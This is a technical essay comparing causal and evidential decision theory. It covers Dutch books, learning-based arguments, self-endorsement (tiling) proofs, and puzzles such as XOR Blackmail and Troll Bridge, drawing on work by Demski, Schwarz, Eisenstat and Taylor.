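Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the premise that under CDT the agent should buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the buyer's probabilities before deliberation, whereas Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must still look best once the agent has chosen it. No option passes this test. A buyer who settles on the first box becomes fairly sure that it is empty and the second is full, and a buyer who settles on neither becomes fairly sure that both are full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will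 end, the box the buyer finally takes is full half the time, and the buyer makes 50 cents on average, while an EDT agent makes nothing.

If the predictor can foresee the outcome, there is no stable choice and no stable indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying neither box is still intuitively better than buying one. He also considers that the norms of rationality may neither permit nor forbid any option here. In that case, paying 20 cents makes sense for someone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered requiring that a choice still look best once made, and they object that this requirement doesn't help the buyer choose in this problem. Schwarz's reply avoids endorsing the losing choice, but it means CDT offers little guidance for a predictable program.

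His version of CDT also comes close to implying Demski's conclusion. When an agent settles on an action and updates its beliefs accordingly, the probabilities it uses for the contents of the boxes are conditional on that action, so cdt(a) equals edt(a) for that action. The two can then differ only for the options the agent has rejected.

Schwarz defends dynamic inconsistency in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, using a case by Arif Ahmed. An agent faces a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains 100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins 25 or loses 75, and a bet against it wins 75 or loses 25.

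| Plan | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on accuracy | 125 | −75 |
| One-box, bet against accuracy | 75 | 75 |
| Two-box, bet on accuracy | 25 | 25 |
| Two-box, bet against accuracy | 175 | −25 |

An agent confident that the predictor foresaw its choice will bet on accuracy in the second stage. Knowing this, and expecting that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, it can one-box in the first stage. But the plan in the last row beats this combination by 50 under either prediction. Schwarz replies that the agent in the first stage can choose only its present act, not a whole plan, and should treat its later act like another person's. Similarly, both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can make the best choice available to them and still end up with a result they would both like to change.

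This is a good answer to the complaint that a better plan existed. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the agent faces a sure loss, because the earlier and later selves in a Dutch book want the same thing. Schwarz writes that it would be "somewhat problematic" if CDT licensed choices that add up to a sure loss, and he denies only that it does so in the case of the two boxes.

A harder case for him comes from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay 60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor puts 0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, 100 in the one after it and −100 in the one before. If the agent has A and intends to keep it, it expects 100 in B, so exchanging looks better. If it intends to exchange, it expects −100 in A and 0 in B, so exchanging still looks better. A CDT agent therefore pays 60 for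 an empty box, while an EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even. Gallow urges caution about what follows from this, and thinks causalists can learn to identify more carefully when one decision is really part of another. Schwarz argues that, as in Newcomb's problem, the predictor treats the two kinds of agent differently, since it puts −100 in the CDT agent's first box and 0 in the EDT agent's, though he too finds the result odd.

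Other defences concern the agent's attitude to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which CDT seems to recommend a risky option over a safe one, and argues that it does so only for a risk-neutral agent. One of these cases, the Frustrater, closely resembles the sale of the two boxes, although Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral. They also suggest a related repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by its worst case. If the first box is probably empty on one distribution and the second is probably empty on another, the agent would buy neither box, yet it would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

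Comparisons of winnings can also favour CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse, and argues that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories. This weakens the argument for EDT that one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's objection to CDT is more specific, because their buyer gives up money to another person when it could have kept all of it.

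### Expectations that experience keeps correcting

Demski also argues from learning that supposing something true should lead to true conclusions, so an agent's counterfactual expectation for the action it takes should match what it gets. A learner can't be expected to meet this standard at once, so *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, 2018) proposes the weaker principle that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactuals. Demski means something like the condition on logical inductors, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit. If an agent repeatedly meets similar situations, its predictions for the actions it takes should not keep differing from the results. The principle doesn't force the agent to open the red door, because it concerns only results that the agent sees.

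His example is a very unfair game of matching pennies. The agent and an opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The opponent always knows what the agent will show, and matches it. Suppose the agent evaluates each action by holding the opponent's coin fixed. If it gives probability q to showing heads itself, it also gives probability q to the opponent's showing heads, so

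cdt(heads) = 1 − q and cdt(tails) = q

If the agent expects to show heads with probability q = 0.7, tails looks better, so it shows tails and its prediction about itself was poor. As it learns, it keeps choosing the side it least expects to choose. Its choices come to look random, q settles at 1/2, and each side seems to be worth 1/2. But the agent gets 0 in every round, so anyone who kept score could correct the 1/2 to 0. An EDT agent that understands the game expects 0 from both sides.

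The error loses the agent a guaranteed payoff if it may also sit out the game and receive 1/4. The CDT agent's values for heads and tails always add up to 1, so at least one of them seems to be worth 1/2 or more. Over 1,000 rounds the agent therefore refuses a sure 250 and gets nothing. (The post has "the EDT agent" pursuing the 1/2 here, but this must be a slip for the CDT agent, since the post has just explained that EDT expects 0.) Alex Appel's *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt* describes the same game and attributes the error to CDT.

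Sam Eisenstat tends to call such environments unfair, because the payoffs depend on what the agent actually does in a way that makes it impossible to do well. Demski blames the counterfactuals instead. If the agent has the option of sitting out, it can do better just by expecting 0 from the game, which supports Demski's view. Not every CDT agent makes the mistake. If the opponent sees the coin before playing, the opponent's move is a physical effect of the agent's, and physical CDT gives the right answer. The figure of 1/2 comes from a rule that holds the opponent's move fixed, as physical CDT does when the opponent is a predictor. A reader of Appel's post notes that an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from the rewards that follow its actions, would treat the opponent's reply as caused by its own move, provided it meets no traps, and so it would expect 0.

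*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives a similar diagnosis for a different Dutch book. It concerns Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. Together with an earlier result, the paper gives a Dutch book against CDT whether she thinks the probability of heads is a third or a half. It suggests this is because CDT lets the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect the agent's choice. In matching pennies, too, the 1/2 comes entirely from wins that never occur.

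The principle can also be used to rule out some of an agent's models. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* considers a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. An agent playing against a copy of itself may use a model in which the copy's behaviour stays fixed while its own action varies. Going straight looks good in that model, so the agent sometimes crashes into its copy. The remedy is to require a model's predictions to match what the agent gets when it uses that model and takes the action. If there are finitely many models, the true model passes this test, and some other conditions hold, the agent's average loss compared with following the true model goes to zero.

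Beliefs that agree with experience are not always better, however. For the robot with the damp hand, which took the 10 mostly on wet days, edt(10) was about 6.5 and cdt(10) was 9. Changing the 9 to 6.5 would make the robot's predictions more accurate but mislead it about what would happen if it changed its habit. If the robot can see whether its hand is wet, the problem disappears, because both kinds of expectation are 10 on dry days and 5 on wet days. So the learning argument works best when the agent knows everything that influences its choice, which is also the condition a related argument from causal graphs requires. Demski uses the learning argument partly to support the assumption that only the decision itself influences the action, but he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

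He conjectures that a farsighted agent in an environment without traps would close the gap between edt(a) and cdt(a) on its own. If edt(a) is well above cdt(a) and the agent thinks the higher figure might be right, trying action a can be worthwhile when enough days remain to use the result. A large gap therefore gives the agent a reason to take the action, and the result is evidence about which figure is right.

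### Agents that endorse their own choices

The same equality helps in proofs about whether an agent would want to keep its own way of choosing actions. Researchers call this tiling, because each version of the agent hands over to another of the same kind. Eisenstat proved that, under certain conditions, an agent based on a logical inductor comes to trust its own actions over a fixed number of future steps at least as much as any other efficiently computable sequence of actions.

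The proof assumes that the agent expects the same utility from "I take whichever action I take" as from the particular action it ends up taking. In matching pennies, a CDT agent violates this assumption because it expects 0 from playing but 1/2 from each side of the coin. Demski shows why the assumption holds if counterfactual and conditional expectations are equal. If one action clearly had the highest expectation, the agent could predict that it would take that action, so it would expect the same utility from acting as from that action. If the agent can't predict its action, the actions it might take must have nearly equal counterfactual expectations, say 0.7. Their conditional expectations are then also 0.7, and so is the average over them, which is the utility the agent expects from acting.

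The equality is sufficient for the assumption but not necessary. An agent that always predicted its own action would also satisfy it, though no designer can guarantee this. For example, someone might reward the agent for being unpredictable by offering it 100 dollars minus an amount that grows with how strongly it expected its own action. The gaps for different actions might also happen to cancel out, which Demski finds odd but can't rule out.

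Eisenstat's theorem doesn't show that an agent would leave its own code alone, because the theorem's conditions hold in counterfactual mugging, where the agent still wants to rewrite itself so that it pays. Appel's *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt* deals with rewriting directly, using an agent that follows EDT and chooses both an action and a successor. Besides the assumption about acting in general and acting in particular, the argument requires that the environment not punish the agent for being the kind that picks the best-looking action, that the agent be able to copy any rival's next move, and that it trust its later beliefs. Under these assumptions, the agent has no reason to prefer a successor that chooses differently.

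Appel finds the proof unsatisfactory, partly because it relies on exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent explores, since an exploring successor doesn't always take the action it considers best. Yet the proof uses conditional expectations for every action, and those expectations got their values from exploration.

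## Do the arguments reach actions that are never taken?

The Dutch book and the argument from learning both apply to actions the agent might still take. But in the 5-and-10 problem, a sensible agent may be certain that it won't take the 5. A third argument, based on causal graphs, also covers such actions if we add an assumption about CDT.

### What a bookmaker can win when an action is rare

In the earlier Dutch book, the agent's counterfactual expectation for taking a box was 6 and its conditional expectation was 2, a gap of 4. The bet on this gap lapses unless the agent takes the box, so the bookmaker's possible profit shrinks with the probability of that action:

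bookmaker's profit < P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

| Probability of taking the box | Limit on the profit when the gap is 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 |

The bookmaker could raise the stakes. At a probability of 0.001, a bet 200 times as large brings the limit back to 0.8. But Demski relied on small stakes to answer the worry that a bet might change the agent's choice. When the probability is 0, larger stakes don't help.

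By the traditional standard, any sure loss is irrational, however small. Demski points out that the standard for logical inductors is more lenient and lets an agent with limited computing power lose some money to bookmakers, as long as its total loss stays bounded. Suppose the bookmaker repeats the scheme every day and the gap stays at 4. If the agent takes the box with probability 1/n on day n, the most the bookmaker can make in total reaches about 58 after a million days and keeps growing without bound. If the probability is 1/n², that maximum never reaches 6.6. The lenient standard therefore requires the agent to let the gap shrink in the first case but allows it to keep the gap forever in the second. Demski thinks there is probably a theorem for actions that become ever rarer while their probabilities add up to infinity, but he hasn't proved one.

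### Preferring a loss to an action one won't take

When P(a) = 0, edt(a) can be defined as a limit, but the agent still won't pay for a bet it is certain will lapse. Demski therefore changes the scheme so that the bookmaker pays first.

Suppose the agent is certain it will choose another prize, worth 7. Its counterfactual expectation for the box is 6, and its conditional expectation, obtained from a limit, is 2. The bookmaker pays the agent 0.1 to accept a bet that gives it 4 − U if it takes the box, where U is the value of what it finds inside. The agent accepts because it expects the bet to lapse. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to cancel the bet for 1.

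| Option | Value according to CDT, leaving out the 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Take the box and keep the bet | 6 + (4 − 6) = 4 |
| Take the box and pay 1 to cancel the bet | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Take the other prize | 7 |

CDT ranks "take the box and pay to cancel" above "take the box", although cancelling means a certain loss of 0.9 on the two trades. Demski considers this moderately damning, but it isn't a Dutch book, because the bookmaker profits only if the agent takes an action it was certain it would not take. The agent actually takes the other prize, so the bet lapses and the agent keeps the 0.1.

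The payment of 0.1 makes the result look stronger than it is, because an agent with no gap, whose two expectations for the box were both 6, would also accept the 0.1 and would also rather pay 1 than keep the bet. To single out the agent with the gap, the bookmaker has to offer the bet without the payment and assume that the agent breaks ties by its limiting expectations. An agent with a conditional expectation of 2 then accepts, because the bet would bring it 4 − 2 = 2 if it took the box. An agent with two expectations of 6 refuses, and an agent with two expectations of 2 accepts but sees no reason to pay to cancel. Only the agent with the gap accepts the bet and then prefers paying to keeping it, and even this agent is certain that it will never have to pay.

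### The argument from causal graphs

Demski's earlier argument, in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, doesn't use bets. It represents a decision problem as a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and its direct effects are its children. The graph has one variable for the agent's action and another for its decision. The decision is a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for the possible actions, such as "take the 10 with probability 0.99 and the 5 with probability 0.01". The argument has four assumptions:

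1. The agent's probabilities agree with the causal graph, so both theories work from the same description of the problem.
2. The agent knows its decision, though it may not know which action will result.
3. The decision is the action's only parent.
4. Every action has a positive probability.

Let d be the decision, and let z describe everything that the action does not affect, such as the contents of a box that somebody has already filled. Each expectation is then an average over the possible values of z:

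edt(a) = sum over z of P(z | a, d) × E(U | a, z, d)

cdt(a) = sum over z of P(z | d) × E(U | a, z, d)

The two formulas differ only in the weights they give to z. EDT's weights treat the action as evidence about z, and CDT's do not. But if the action depends only on the decision and some further chance, an agent that already knows the decision gets no further evidence about z from the action. So P(z | a, d) = P(z | d), and the two expectations are equal. The fourth assumption ensures that none of these conditional probabilities requires dividing by zero.

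The robot with the damp hand had two different expectations for the 10 because it took the 10 mostly on wet days. If it knows that today's decision is "take the 10 with probability 0.9", it can infer without looking that its hand is wet, and both expectations are then 5. Philosophers call this reasoning the tickle defence of EDT. Once a smoker has noticed the craving that a hidden condition causes, smoking gives no further evidence of the condition.

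The equality does not determine which theory's usual recommendation must change. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows that the agent will one-box with probability 0.9, but can't foresee the random choice, and fills the large box with probability 0.9. Under both theories, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing 10, so EDT now favours two-boxing. If the predictor can also foresee the random choice, its prediction is correlated with the action even when the agent knows its decision. By the third assumption, the prediction must then count as an effect of the action, so CDT in the broad sense values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1, as EDT does.

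For actions of probability zero, Demski replaces the fourth assumption with a limit. In a sequence of agents that take the 5 with probability 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, each knowing its own mixed strategy, every agent has cdt(5) = edt(5) = 5. If an agent that never takes the 5 gets both expectations from the limit of this sequence, both are also 5. Demski had not shown that a strategy satisfying all the assumptions always exists, and without one the argument would apply to no agent. He credits Taylor's existence proof for COEDT with showing that an agent can have this much self-knowledge.

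*Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* already considers adding a little artificial uncertainty so that EDT can evaluate such actions, but asks how the agent would know "in what way to add this uncertainty". This is the same problem as with the slip and the fault. The third assumption partly solves it. A fault that makes the agent take the 10 and also ruins the payoff is a second parent of the action, so the assumption excludes it, and edt(10) is 10. But the conclusion then depends on the claim that nothing except the decision influences the action.

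### Is the decision the action's only parent?

Demski regards this as his shakiest assumption, since it is easy to describe problems that violate it. He suspects that such descriptions usually get the causal structure wrong, and that the supposed extra parents of the action are really its children. An agent that experimented with its actions would see these variables change along with them, so it would look to the agent as if the actions were affecting the variables. Demski offers this as an intuition, not a proof.

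Taylor objected with a case in which two distant copies of a deterministic agent receive the same information and each choose an action. An agent that is unsure what either copy will do should expect them to do the same thing. Neither copy physically affects the other, so their actions must be correlated for another reason. If each copy treats the other's action as an effect of its own, each action causes the other, but a causal graph can't contain such a loop.

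In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, for example, an agent facing its copy has edt(cooperate) = 2 and edt(defect) = 1. If the agent instead holds the copy's action fixed and gives probability q to the copy cooperating, then cdt(cooperate) = 2q and cdt(defect) = 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. EDT therefore recommends cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting for any q. The assumption that the decision is the only parent is supposed to prevent this disagreement.

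Demski replied that he had in mind a version of CDT that follows logical dependence, in which an agent counts as controlling its exact copy. Taylor granted that exact copies are less of a problem, because the only relevant fact is what the program outputs, and both actions can depend on it. But two programs can be correlated without being identical. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal specifying its action, and once it knows its signal, its action is no further evidence about the other players. An agent in COEDT knows only the probability distribution over oracles, not which oracle it is using, so its action is still evidence about what other agents do.

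COEDT therefore violates the assumption in some cases where every action has positive probability. In Taylor's own counterexample, the empty threat kept the second chooser's conditional expectation for picking 1 at 0.1. If the second chooser holds the first one's action fixed, its counterfactual expectation for picking 1 is about 0.99. As the mistakes become rarer, both expectations converge, but edt(1) stays at 0.1 while this cdt(1) approaches 1. A defender of the equality could reject the rule that holds the first chooser's action fixed, but would need a reason other than the convergence of the expectations.

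### Must a counterfactual expectation be a limit?

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski acknowledges that his arguments from bets, learning and tiling constrain only what an agent expects from actions it keeps taking. Two agents can each be right about the actions they take and still choose differently forever, because they disagree about actions neither of them tests. COEDT can define conditional expectations for untaken actions, but Demski asks, "where is the argument that counterfactual beliefs must equal these?"

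He considers one proposal, which is to require every CDT agent to be a limit of CDT agents that always mix, much as in trembling-hand perfection. Suppose the n-th agent in such a sequence takes action a with a positive probability that shrinks to zero. If the arguments for ordinary cases succeed, cdtₙ(a) = edtₙ(a) for every n. If the final agent's expectations are the limits of these, then

cdt(a) = lim cdtₙ(a) = lim edtₙ(a) = edt(a)

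The mathematics is sound if the limits exist. But Demski says the argument would have force only if someone gave a reason for the requirement, and he doesn't give one.

EDT has a reason to use limits, because otherwise edt(5) is 0/0. CDT doesn't have that reason when it already has a rule that gives the 5 a value, such as "the payment is the face value of the bill taken". Requiring CDT to use limits also wouldn't be enough by itself to establish the equality. In the box example, a physical-CDT agent can expect 6 from taking the box however rarely it does so, and the limit of 6, 6, 6, ... is 6. The equality follows only if the mixing agents already use the conditional figure of 2 instead of 6, perhaps because of the Dutch book.

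The bound on the bookmaker's profit suggests a standard that permits a larger gap as the action becomes rarer. If an agent may lose up to 0.004 in each such choice, its gap can be 0.02 when P(a) is 0.2, 4 when P(a) is 0.001, and any size when P(a) is 0. One might defend the requirement by appealing to continuity, because it seems odd to require an expectation of 2 from an agent that takes the box once in a million times but allow 6 from one that never does. Under this standard, however, the permitted gap grows steadily, without a sudden jump at zero. Someone who thinks every sure loss is equally irrational will reject the standard, but even that person has no sure loss to point to when the probability is zero.

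### XOR Blackmail

A case called XOR Blackmail shows that the disagreement can affect what an agent does. Soares and Fallenstein devised an early version in which a share-trading program faces a possible scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. The program receives a message from a researcher who is known to be honest and has read its source code. The version below is from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

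An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cause 1,000,000 dollars of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay 1,000 dollars if it received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains all this, and the predictor is never wrong.

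| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | letter; loses 1,000 | no letter; loses 1,000,000 |
| Agent that would refuse | no letter; loses nothing | letter; loses 1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives and the agent is certain it will refuse. It can conclude that it has termites, so its conditional and counterfactual expectations for refusing are both −1,000,000. Physical CDT evaluates paying by holding the termites fixed and adding the payment, which gives cdt(pay) = −1,001,000. The ratio formula leaves edt(pay) undefined, but we can take a limit as the chance of paying goes to zero. If the agent has any chance of paying and the predictor foresees the payment, an agent that receives the letter and pays has no termites. The conditional expectation is therefore −1,000 for every nonzero chance of paying, and so is the limit.

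| After the letter | Conditional expectation | Counterfactual expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Pay | −1,000 | −1,001,000 |

The two expectations are equal for the action the agent takes and differ by a million dollars for the other. CDT recommends refusing and EDT recommends paying. The bookmaker can't exploit the gap while the agent is certain that it will refuse. If the agent gives paying a probability of 0.001, the probability of termites given the letter falls to 0.999, so cdt(pay) is −1,000,000. The gap is then 999,000 dollars, and the bookmaker can extract up to 999 dollars per letter.

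Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an EDT agent can avoid paying only if its probability of paying is zero, which leaves it unable to evaluate paying. They quote with approval James Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be the right theory if someone else must first find the best action and convince the agent that it will take it. The limit removes this exception because it gives paying a value of −1,000, so an agent that uses the limit pays.

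The choice of limit also matters here. If the agent's rare payments were slips that the predictor could not foresee, the predictor would treat the agent as a refuser and send the letter only when there were termites. Paying would then be worth −1,001,000 in both columns, so the gap would disappear. The original problem rules this out by making the predictor infallible.

Demski illustrates his concession with XOR Blackmail. He says that under either theory the agent expects no disaster after its action, and that both forecasts are right. That doesn't fit the original problem, in which a refuser receives the letter only if it has termites. After the letter arrives, a CDT agent that knows it will refuse should expect the disaster. It could reasonably expect no disaster only before the letter arrived, if termites were unlikely. Demski's main point still holds, because the refuser correctly expects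 to lose 1,000,000 and the payer 1,000.

A note added to *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* acknowledges that its framework can't represent this problem. The agent reads the letter before it decides, but whether the letter comes depends on what the agent would decide. What the agent would do doesn't affect whether the house has termites, but the predictor uses both facts to decide whether to send the letter, so once the letter has arrived, each is evidence about the other. The note calls the case a "counterexample-in-spirit" because, under an intuitive notion of causality, paying doesn't remove termites, but an EDT agent that experimented with paying would learn that it does.

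### Choosing a policy before the letter

Demski nevertheless thinks XOR Blackmail shouldn't count against the equality. In his view, the mistake is to choose an action after reading the letter instead of choosing a policy before any letter arrives, as updateless decision theory recommends. The predictor in XOR Blackmail examines how the agent would respond to a letter it may never receive, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the choice the agent actually faces. The agent's payoff in XOR Blackmail can therefore depend on what it would have done in a situation that never occurs.

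If termites have a probability of 1 in 100, the two policies have these average results:

- Always refuse: 0.01 × −1,000,000 = −10,000
- Always pay: 0.01 × −1,000,000 + 0.99 × −1,000 = −10,990

Choosing a policy before any prediction is made neither causes termites nor gives evidence about them, so conditional and counterfactual expectations agree, and both favour refusing. Demski suggests that rational CDT agents might come to act as EDT recommends in some class of problems that excludes those requiring updateless reasoning. He has not defined this class precisely.

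This reply explains why paying is a mistake, but it doesn't show that the two expectations must match after the letter. An agent that has received the letter can still ask what would happen if it paid, and both −1,000 and −1,001,000 remain available as answers. The reply also risks being circular if the only sign that a problem requires updateless reasoning is that the two theories disagree about it.

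Demski later doubted that the two questions could be separated. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he writes that he had kept his account of counterfactuals simple and blamed every bad result on the lack of updateless reasoning, which he came to think was very likely wrong. The Dutch book is an objection to one kind of dynamic inconsistency, but EDT has other kinds, and he could see no good reason to object only to the kind that EDT avoids. He no longer endorses the research direction he proposed in that post, though he still accepts most of its observations.

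### Would a farsighted agent test the gap?

Finally, Demski conjectures that a farsighted agent in an environment without traps would close the gap between the two expectations on its own, because the gap gives it a reason to try the action. If so, the action will not become very rare until the gap has closed. The strength of this reason depends on the agent's other options. Suppose the best alternative reliably yields 5 a day.

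| cdt(a) | edt(a) | What a CDT agent does | Does it test the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | takes a, because it expects 8 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | tries a if enough days remain | yes, if it is farsighted |
| 3 | 4 | takes the alternative | not because of the gap |

In the last row, the agent would reject action a whichever figure was right, so it gains nothing by finding out. It may have other reasons to try the action, but the gap between the figures doesn't give it one. The argument therefore supports convergence only where the gap could change the agent's choice, although Demski states the conjecture for all counterfactual expectations.

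XOR Blackmail raises a different difficulty, because a test that corrects the agent's forecast of what follows a payment can still lead it to a worse policy. Suppose the agent faces a new rumour and the same predictor every year. A farsighted refuser can test its expectation of −1,001,000 by paying the next time it receives a letter, at a cost of 1,000 dollars. The predictor foresees the payment and sends a letter only if there are no termites. The agent pays, finds its house undamaged, and has evidence for the conditional figure of −1,000. If it always pays from then on, it loses 990 dollars a year more on average than if it had kept refusing. To notice the mistake, it has to include the years without letters and see that termites are as common as before.

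*CDT=EDT=UDT* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent never tests its belief about one of its actions. The boxes are transparent, and the small one contains 100 dollars while the large one may contain 1,000. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent, on seeing it full, would take it alone. The agent therefore never takes both boxes when the large one is full, even if it explores at random, because the predictor also foresees its exploration. If the agent relies on a logical inductor, a trader with enough initial wealth can make it expect anything from taking both. If the trader bets on a catastrophe, the agent takes only the large box and gets 1,000 dollars. If the trader bets on a large reward, the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one full, so it usually finds that box empty.

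Demski sees a possible way to correct such beliefs. The agent can calculate what it would have done on seeing a full box and compare this with what happened. On the days when it would have taken both boxes, the large box was empty. This is evidence about the consequences of an action the agent never had the chance to take. Demski had not found a learning algorithm that uses this evidence properly.

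The conjecture also remains unproved. It does not apply to shortsighted agents, or to agents that suspect a trap, such as the one facing the red door. Demski accepts that these agents' two expectations may differ for ever, and that the agents may be rational not to investigate. He would still be suspicious of an agent that claimed its two expectations differed, because he thinks this never happens to well-informed agents.

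## Is there a reason to keep the two kinds of belief apart?

If well-informed agents never find a gap between their conditional and counterfactual expectations, a designer could build agents that treat the two as equal. Demski was tempted to do this, but he worried that such an agent would fail a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a short proof about its own reasoning leads it to refuse to cross a bridge that would have held. He came to think that an agent should hold the two kinds of belief separately, even though they should almost always agree.

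### A troll that punishes faulty logic

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) describes an agent that gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, meaning that its logic is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. This troll stops agents that reason in a certain way, whatever they believed at first. The troll in *Musings on Exploration*, which punishes exploration, stops only learners that start with a low estimate of the value of crossing.

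The agent follows EDT with a version of the chicken rule. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if there is a tie. It assigns probability 1 to whatever its proof system proves and 0 to whatever the system refutes.

If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll destroys the bridge. Suppose the agent gives probability 0 only to what its system has refuted. The rule then makes the agent cross only if the system has proved that the agent won't cross. The system could then also prove from the agent's code that the agent will cross, so the system would be inconsistent.

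The agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but it can believe that it is. If it is 99 per cent sure, crossing seems worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. It still doesn't cross, because of a proof about statement B, "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose B has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Since B has a proof, the agent gives it probability 1. Unless crossing has probability 0, edt(cross) is then −10, which is worse than the 0 from staying. So the agent can only have crossed because of the chicken rule.
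4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is what B states. So if B has a proof, B is true. The system can work this out itself from the code of the agent and the troll.
6. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof that the 10 pays nothing, B has a proof.

The agent accepts the proof, concludes that edt(cross) is −10, and stays. Its 99 per cent confidence plays no part in the argument, so a different figure would not help. The size of the penalty does not matter either. If the penalty were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile as long as the chance that the agent's logic is consistent were above about one in ten million, but the agent would still refuse to cross.

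One reader noticed that the first version of the proof in *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The steps above follow a later version that drops this supposition first. Another reader objected that a retelling, *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), assumes the agent's logic is consistent, which the agent can't assume in its own proofs. The steps above don't need that assumption. They show that the agent's logic is faulty if B has a proof and the agent crosses anyway.

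Being unsure about logic protects the agent only until it finds the proof. Demski says, without giving the details, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the proof and start refusing to cross. The same may happen to an agent that can search only proofs of limited length, because Löb's theorem has a version for such searches, though it needs further assumptions.

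Designers adopted the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge the rule makes a new one possible. Dropping the rule would bring back the original spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common.

### Is it a mistake to stay?

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the original example, in which an agent chooses between two actions and there is no bridge. The first action pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The second pays 5. The agent takes the first action only if it finds a proof that doing so pays 10.

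Suppose the agent takes the first action and arithmetic is consistent. The agent must have found its proof, so arithmetic can prove that the agent takes the first action and gets 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes the first action, arithmetic is inconsistent and the agent gets 0.

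An agent that acts only on proofs has a good reason to take the 5, because it can't prove that the other action is better. But it is oddly certain that the other action would bring 0, as if its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* found this reasoning sane. If such an agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski answered with a chess analogy. A player sees that exposing her queen would let her force checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players expose their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move.

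Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect poor play after a move if there is a separate reason to think the move foolish. He still objected to calling a move foolish only because one would play badly after it, if one expects to play badly only because the move is foolish. He was unsure whether the agent that acts only on proofs makes this mistake. The probabilistic agent seems harder to defend, because it can take calculated risks and had no earlier reason to think crossing foolish.

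Another reader pointed out that the proof-based argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that the troll could then destroy the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. This change makes the example work again, but it makes the troll look designed to defeat one particular program. Demski accepts that what the troll counts as a bad reason has to depend on the theory being tested, and thinks the test is fair if supporters of that theory would agree the reason is bad. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory don't agree, because they think the agent does control whether arithmetic is consistent.

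### Trusting proofs a little less

The argument fails if the agent might see a proof of B and not believe it. An agent that uses an ordinary logical inductor can't do this, because once B has a proof, a trader can safely bet enough on it to overwhelm everyone else. *Passing Troll Bridge*, which is older than Demski's account, describes an inductor that limits how many bets a trader can make. The agent may then still doubt B after a proof appears, so step 3 fails and the agent crosses. But in the 5-and-10 problem, enormous bets are useful because they make the agent act on a proof that the 10 pays out.

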